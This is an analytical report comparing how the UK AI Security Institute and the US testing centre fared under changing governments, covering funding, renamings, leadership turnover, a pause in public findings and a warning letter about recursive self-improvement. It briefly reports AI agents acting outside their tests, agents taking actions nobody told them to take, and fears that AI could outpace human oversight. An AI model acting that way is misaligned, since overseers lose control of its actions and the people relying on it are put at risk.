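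In Britain, strong backing at the top has mostly brought money, both to a body embedded in government and to one at arm's length. Sunak took a personal interest in AI, and his government paid for the Taskforce early. Burnham has also taken a personal interest, and his first Budget added £120 million. ARIA is outside any ministry, but the government promised £800 million for it in the 2020 Budget, when Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, was its main champion.

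The American record fits this pattern less well. Biden's officials created the US centre, made it central to their AI policy and asked Congress for tens of millions of dollars more for 2025, but Congress did not provide the money. The centre's budget then stayed at $10 million under Trump, even though his officials had quite different aims for it.

The two countries' constitutions probably account for much of this. A British prime minister with a majority in the Commons can normally get a budget through Parliament with few changes, so projects the prime minister backs soon get funded. An American president can only ask Congress for the money. Congress also had to choose between the centre and NIST's other work, and few members had a strong reason to choose the centre.

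A leader's interest therefore seems to bring money when the leader also controls spending, though even the British case is complicated. The £120 million came three months after AI agents acted outside their tests at OpenAI and at the institute itself. Hürriyet Daily News describes those incidents as adding to the pressure on governments, so any prime minister might have spent more that autumn. The budget also held up under Starmer, who emphasized AI safety less in public than Sunak had, so an established budget can apparently last under a less enthusiastic leader.

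The next American budgets will better test whether a leader's interest brings in money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News, and some people hope that closer ties to Trump will bring both. If Trump asks for a large increase and Congress again votes $10 million, control of spending will look more important than a leader's interest. If the money arrives soon after his request, the simpler explanation, his interest, will look stronger.

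### What ministers did with the Mythos findings

In April 2026, the UK institute reported on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, responded within days with an open letter to British businesses. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, they warned that AI was rapidly changing the threat from hackers and asked company boards to take responsibility for their defences.

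Vickers (2026), in *Mythos And AI Hacking*, describes what else the government did that spring. Jarvis invited technology firms to help develop AI for a national cyber defence project, though the details were unclear. A month after Mythos was announced, British officials were still negotiating with Anthropic over access for banks and other businesses. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for companies that supply essential services and the firms that run their computer systems, was also moving through Parliament. Ministers had introduced it months before Mythos, so the institute's findings cannot have prompted it.

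Anthropic's announcement might have led to the open letter even without the institute, and Kendall and Jarvis were partly repeating earlier advice. The institute contributed an independent check. Anthropic's claim that its model was too dangerous to release was a responsible warning but also good publicity. Without independent testing, ministers who repeated it would have been relying on a company's description of its own product. The institute could tell them that the skills were real, and that its testers had given the model explicit instructions and access under controlled conditions. The institute also found that performance improved with more computing power, which suggested that the threat would grow.

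Placing the institute inside the department that Kendall ran may have helped ministers act on its findings sooner. But the institute had published its main results, and ministers could have acted just as fast on a public report from an arm's-length body. The case for keeping the institute inside the department would be stronger if testers had given ministers important details that the institute could not publish, but there is no public evidence on whether they did.

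The findings did not lead ministers to restrict developers. A parliamentarian asked whether the government would require independent safety assessments before companies developed AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Kanishka Narayan replied on 28 April that rules for nearly all AI should apply "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament, and described the institute's role as building evidence to inform decisions. The institute's influence was much more visible in what ministers told potential victims of hacking than in what they required of companies whose models could hack.

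By October the government was doing more to protect itself. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots using frontier AI had helped officials find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems. Ministers planned to extend the work and to consider rules for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were also preparing a response to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", a firmer line than he had taken in April. The July incidents came in between, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the Mythos findings.

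In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. An investigation is still under way, so the attack does not show that ministers ignored the institute. Even a correct warning can do little about old equipment, and according to Vickers, a government review found that 28 per cent of central government systems relied on outdated technology in 2024, up from 26 per cent a year earlier.

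The US centre's influence on policy is harder to see, partly because it has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In the June dispute over Fable 5, officials apparently acted on its judgement that Anthropic's first fixes were inadequate. But ABC News reports that Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, not from the government's own testers, though they may be contributing privately.

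### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026, the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development. Burnham read parts of it aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs, mostly committee chairs, who question the prime minister a few times a year.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without people (recursive self-improvement). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them.

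Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quotes the directors' warnings that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, and that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it had begun. The second warning implies that governments should not wait for proof.

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the institute's figures on the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert. At first, this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, or growing more than fivefold a year, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still.

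Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. The Prime Minister's Office put out its own announcement at 3.14 that Monday afternoon and de Zoete and Burnikell's letter ten minutes later. Burnham announced several measures:

- Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four principles cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI out of the wrong hands.
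- He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.
- The institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and would offer its expertise to other countries.
- Officials would investigate the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and urgently review every department's cyber defences.

### Did the letter change the prime minister's mind?

Burnham told the committee that the letter had arrived only the day before. A government would struggle to agree four principles, a Cabinet committee and a named international compact overnight, so at least some of those decisions must have predated the letter.

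His public record also suggests this. In September he acknowledged in the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He also promised that month to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The institute's extra £120 million came in October. On 28 November, the day before the letter, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

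Other people had pressed similar ideas on Burnham. Liam Byrne's committee published its report on AI safety on 18 November, and two of the gaps it identified, independent verification and incident reporting, closely match parts of Burnham's principles. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript of the exchange with a short introduction, Byrne (2026) presents the prime minister as having picked up many of the report's principles. Byrne has an obvious interest in this interpretation. Burnham himself credited the institute, the laboratories and other leaders, and said some people in the companies had told him intervention was needed.

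Burnham also went further than the letter. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes to the institute the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says this himself after he finishes quoting. The phrase "dangerous tipping point" also appears to be his. A politician who already wanted to sound an alarm might well strengthen a careful warning.

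But the institute may have influenced Burnham before the date of the letter. He had been talking to the institute for days beforehand, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and the letter may have put in writing what its directors had already told him. His September promise concerned AI's place on an international agenda. By 30 November he was warning about systems that could build themselves, the subject of the letter's main passages. The institute could have shaped that warning even if he had chosen the G20 as his platform months earlier.

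The directors' caution also counts against the idea that they wrote the letter to order. Its central passages include the words "highly uncertain", which Burnham read aloud to MPs. Downing Street would probably have preferred a letter without those words if it had only wanted a supporting document.

His request for publication does little to show which explanation is right, because a prime minister would want the public to read the letter whether it had persuaded him or he needed an expert's support for a decision he had already made.

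Evidence of how the letter came about would be more useful. If Burnham's staff asked for it or commented on drafts, that would strengthen the case that he had already made his choice. The case for influence would be stronger if the directors sent the letter unprompted, or had given the same advice before his staff first drafted the four principles. MPs could ask for the dates of the advice and the first draft, though Britain's freedom of information law lets officials withhold papers about policymaking when they judge that secrecy serves the public interest.

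It would also help to know what happened to advice that ministers did not want. The public saw this letter because the prime minister chose to release it, and an inconvenient letter might have stayed private. One published success therefore cannot show how often ministers listen to the institute. The most convincing evidence would be an unwelcome warning that led ministers to take a difficult step they had previously resisted.

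The most likely account, from what is public so far, is that Burnham had already decided to make AI a priority, and that the institute helped to decide which danger he emphasised and how confidently he could speak about it. If so, the institute had real influence, though more on the argument for a policy than on the decision to have one. Embedding probably made that influence easier to exert, because the directors were by then working inside the prime minister's own department. An arm's-length body could have sent the same letter, though perhaps without the days of conversation beforehand.

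As of 5 December, the main promises have yet to be carried out. The government's National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December, and the institute's proposals for standards are due before the Miami meeting. The review of departments' defences has only just begun. Burnham can create a Cabinet committee, but he cannot make other G20 members sign a compact. He has offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation but has not said they must accept it.

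## What changes of government did to the institutes' names, priorities and leadership

The UK institute has worked under three prime ministers since November 2023, and the US centre has worked under two presidents. Both now have different names, but a government can change an institute's name or its work without changing the other.

Renaming changes only an institute's name, reprioritisation changes what its staff work on, and loss of capacity means they can do less work of any kind because they have lost colleagues, leaders, money or access to models. An order to stop publishing is harder to classify, because the testers may carry on as before, but people outside government who relied on their reports lose as much as if the institute had done less testing.

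### Bias out, crime in

Sunak's ministers gave the UK institute a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Starmer's government kept the remit and the name for seven months. Then Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, "AI Security Institute", at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. He argued that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He wrote that other programmes in his department dealt with those, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports ways of reducing discrimination. The department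 therefore still worked on bias, but a scheme of that kind does not replace testing frontier models.

Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to do research directly with the Home Office, and he "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. "Security" in the institute's new name still included the risk that models themselves might cause harm without a malicious user, for which Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

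The timing suggests that Kyle may also have wanted an institute that sounded less like a project of the previous American administration. On the day of his announcement, US Vice President JD Vance attacked European restrictions on speech at the same conference. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. But Kyle did not mention Washington in his letter, and there is no public evidence that American officials asked for the change.

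### What changed in the British institute's work

The AI Security Institute's later publications fit Kyle's instruction about open models. In July 2026 it published results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and mentioned similar internal tests from 2025. It might have done this work without the instruction, because Chinese open-weight models were improving quickly.

Research on society also continued. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published a study in *Science* of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, with nearly 77,000 British participants. This topic is close to misinformation, which was part of Sunak's original remit. Work on bias is the most likely to have been cut, but it is hard to judge how much was lost, because the institute's published tests already focused on chemistry, biology, hacking and safeguards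 before Kyle's letter.

The renaming also caused no visible loss of capacity. The institute's technical staff has more than tripled since May 2024. No published figures show that people left because they disliked the new direction, though some may have. Ian Hogarth has been chair throughout, but the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, for about eleven months before Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026.

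Andy Burnham's government made a larger administrative change than Starmer's had. It abolished the institute's parent department and moved the institute into the prime minister's own department, but kept its name. Burnham has since given the institute more diplomatic work, including the proposals for international standards that he promised in November. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it that autumn as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

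Britain's record is reassuring, but its institute has not faced a severe test, because no prime minister has yet taken office disliking its work. Sunak founded the institute, Starmer's party had promised tougher AI rules than Sunak's, and Burnham belongs to Starmer's party.

### Washington's first renaming

The US centre faced a less friendly government after Trump returned to office. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left within weeks, in February 2025. News reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss many recently hired staff, which was a threat to a centre only a year old. The centre has not published how many people it lost, but at least some of its senior experts stayed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. It also reports that many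 people consider the centre's technical talent among the strongest in Washington.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

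Despite that language, his list of tasks kept much of the institute's earlier work. The centre would stay in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The new tasks concerned rivalry with other countries. The centre was to look for hidden "backdoors" in adversaries' models, assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI, oppose foreign regulation and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

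The list also made "demonstrable risks" the centre's focus and did not mention models that act against their operators' wishes. Kyle had kept that risk in the British remit four months earlier, so its absence from the list is one of the clearest differences between the two reprioritisations.

The centre's published work changed accordingly. Under Biden, NIST had announced a joint American and British test of an unreleased model and draft guidance on preventing the misuse of AI. Under Trump, most of the centre's published reports on individual models were about Chinese ones. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's model was China's most capable so far but still behind leading American models. Such reports are useful to buyers, and also to American officials following the competition with China in AI.

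By March 2026, NIST (2026) was listing five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The international network of similar bodies to which the centre belonged had replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science". In a February 2026 notice about the network, NIST (2026) said that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

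Then the White House changed direction again. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the testing agreements of May 2026 a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Trump was president throughout, so the centre's priorities changed without a change of president.

Even the new policy was unsteady. TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the department soon took down its web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the department gave no explanation. The agreements survived, and NIST's announcement of them remained online.

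### Three heads in four months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. It replaced him within days, while he was still completing his entry formalities, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* gives a harsher account, citing a *Washington Post* report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

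The abrupt reversal fits the *Post*'s explanation better than it fits a concern about conflicts of interest, though the department has not confirmed the *Post*'s account. It is reasonable to worry about a director who comes from a company that the centre tests, but that worry would normally arise before an appointment and lead to rules about shares and about which decisions he could take. Burns's career was publicly known when the department chose him, and OpenAI and Anthropic were the centre's oldest partners.

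His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science under Trump and then spent almost four years at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be true, but NIST quoted him simply as the centre's director when it announced the May agreements.

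Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press examined the centre's position. Raman therefore led both the centre and the rest of NIST for at least three and a half months.

This turnover reduces capacity even if no testers left. A new director needs time to learn which tests matter and to earn the trust of developers' security teams. An acting director has less authority to argue with the White House, and candidates who saw what happened to Burns might not want the job.

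### The pause in public reports

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that put other agencies in charge of a new testing process. It required the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified way to measure models' hacking skills. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers.

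A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They feared that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The centre was expected to keep testing internally.

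The fear of misuse was reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But testers can publish a model's overall performance and withhold the methods, as the UK institute had done with Mythos Preview in April.

The pause was never complete. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July and judged the model roughly equal overall to GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI seven months earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the British institute, followed six days later. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes were still working together a month after Lutnick's export order on Anthropic's models.

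On 5 December, NIST's public list showed no assessment of a model later than Kimi K3. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 report, but the gap is consistent with the Associated Press account. The centre has continued to publish guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. Lutnick's list of June 2025 had left out this danger, but the centre returned to it after the incidents of summer 2026, under the same secretary. In late November, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on how to measure the help that a model gives its users.

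Some findings also reach the public through a partner. FedScoop describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the centre and published on 28 October. Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The government had chosen the subject, but Scale, a private company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses, decided what to release.

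Members of both parties objected to the pause. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the directors' departures, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. He also pointed out that, under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. The centre had reportedly stopped publishing such findings too.

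If Khanna is right, the pause affected one of Trump's own priorities as well as those left over from Biden. That makes it look more like the result of several offices competing for control and less like a deliberate change of priorities.

### A testing framework that nobody outside could read

The White House also chose not to publish its testing framework. When it called the framework final on 3 August, it did not disclose the testing measures or the date on which companies would start using them, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

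Two critics complained that officials were making the rules out of sight, though their reasons for objecting differed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who feared a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wants federal oversight of frontier AI, argued that this oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

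The centre has a role in this framework, but outsiders cannot tell how large that role is or whether officials must act on the centre's findings.

### A new word and a new line of command

The centre took its third name after Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 2026. The day after the order, NIST edited *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on the subject. The centre's task list on NIST's website is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Scale's partnership with the centre, which dates from February 2025, outlasted both changes of name. The autumn renaming therefore changed almost none of the centre's work.

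A more important change followed with much less publicity. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people deciding AI policy.

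The Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News, cited two anonymous sources who described informal reporting to a White House office. The story does not name the office, but Kratsios's and Cairncross's are the obvious candidates.

The story also reported that the centre had lost staff. It dated Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Budd had written in June.

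Critics of the arrangement feared the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hoped instead for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. The White House replied only with a general statement that mentioned Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force".

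No published evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. The evidence that the White House silenced the centre is stronger, but the silencing began in June, at least four months before the reported change in the line of command, so the White House evidently did not need a formal link to the centre to do it.

There is also some basis for the hope of more prominence. Transformer argues that the administration had "sidelined" the centre by July. The centre's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before Lutnick took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but senior figures close to Trump settled the matter among themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the unnamed official's claim that the centre's judgement had delayed the model's return. Perhaps the centre had a say in the technical repairs but not in the original decision. If distance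 from the president caused the neglect, moving closer might help, though there is no sign yet that the move has brought more money.

The Associated Press compared the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. That agency is also part of a government department, and the president chooses its head. It can still publish and set standards because acts of Congress give it those jobs. The comparison is therefore a better argument for giving the centre a legal duty to publish than for distancing it from politicians.

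### The two records side by side

| Point of comparison | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the top | Sunak to Starmer, July 2024; Starmer to Burnham, of the same party, 2026 | Biden to Trump, January 2025 |
| Renaming | Once, February 2025 | Twice, June 2025 and autumn 2026 |
| What lost priority | Bias and freedom of speech | Safety as a general aim |
| What ministers added | Criminal misuse; a leading role in testing open and closed models | Adversaries' models, competition with China, opposition to foreign regulation |
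| Models acting against instructions | Kept in the remit | Absent from the 2025 task list; covered in guidance of October 2026 |
| Leadership | Same chair throughout; interim director for about eleven months | Three heads between April and July 2026; no permanent one by 8 November |
| Staff | Growth to more than 100 technical staff | Departures, in unknown numbers; some senior experts stayed |
| Public findings on models | Continued | Pause ordered in June 2026; two reports on Chinese models in July, none listed since |
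| Line of command | Technology department, then the prime minister's department from July 2026 | Commerce secretary, and reportedly a White House office |

Both governments renamed their institutes and changed their priorities, but only the American government visibly damaged its institute's capacity. Both institutes were close to politicians, so closeness alone cannot explain the difference. The American institute was smaller, so each departure hurt it more, and several powerful officials were competing to run American AI policy. In Britain, Starmer's ministers wanted roughly the institute they had inherited.

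### What insulation would have prevented

NIST's reputation for neutral measurement, built over more than a century, did not protect the centre, although some people had expected it to. Lutnick changed the centre's tasks, and the administration replaced Burns and paused the reports. A reputation protects an agency only if ignoring it hurts politicians, and few voters had heard of the centre.

Internal rules are not much stronger, because the department that wrote them can also delete them. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy that summer. The dispute concerned the Census Bureau, but NIST is also part of the Commerce Department.

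Legal protections would have worked better against some of these harms than others. A duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details, would probably have helped most. Officials would have had to justify each omission or ask Congress to change the law. Without such a duty, Budd and Khanna could only write letters. Congress could also specify in law whom the director reports to, which would make an informal arrangement with the White House harder to defend.

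A fixed term would have offered less protection than it seems to. If Burns had not formally started, his term would not have begun, and Fall could have resigned in any case. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent employment boards while their lawsuits continued, so a president may be able to dismiss even an official whose term Congress has fixed.

The departures of early 2025 would have been even harder to prevent. Kelly had come from Biden's White House, and specialists who dislike a new government's aims can leave any institute, even one with strong legal protection. Secure funding might have reassured those who feared dismissal.

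Transformer suggests that writing the centre into law would help to insulate it from political influence. The House bill would make the centre harder to abolish but leave it under the commerce secretary. Nobody abolished the centre in 2025 or 2026, and the bill would do much less about the dangers it has already faced.

### Which changes a government was entitled to make

Some of these changes were ordinary democratic politics. Elected governments may decide that public money should go to studying the risks of biological weapons and fraud before bias, or that American testers should study Chinese models. Kyle explained his choice in a letter that he placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, and Lutnick published his list of tasks, so people who disagreed knew what had changed and who was responsible.

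If Parliament had insulated those choices by writing Sunak's 2023 remit into law, Kyle might have needed an amending act to set up a team on AI-assisted crime. A broader legal remit could avoid this, but it would do less to restrain a minister who wanted to neglect part of it.

Ministers have a stronger claim to choose what an institute studies than to control its findings. A government can properly keep directions for carrying out an attack secret, but it has no good reason to hide a model's general performance because the result embarrasses a company or an official. The American pause may have had a legitimate purpose, but the administration did not publish the instruction or its reasons, so neither Congress nor the public can tell whether the secrecy was meant to prevent harm or embarrassment.

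The choice of director falls somewhere between the two. Politicians can reasonably want a head who will carry out their policy, and Fall was well qualified. Removing a scientist because of a quarrel with a former employer would be much harder to justify, since the quarrel has nothing to do with the scientist's competence or willingness to follow the policy.

The White House may coordinate federal agencies, and a president who takes AI seriously might sensibly want the testers nearby. The trouble with the arrangement the Associated Press described is its informality. Congress can question a commerce secretary about orders given to the centre, but it may struggle to find out about requests from an office with no official responsibility for the centre.
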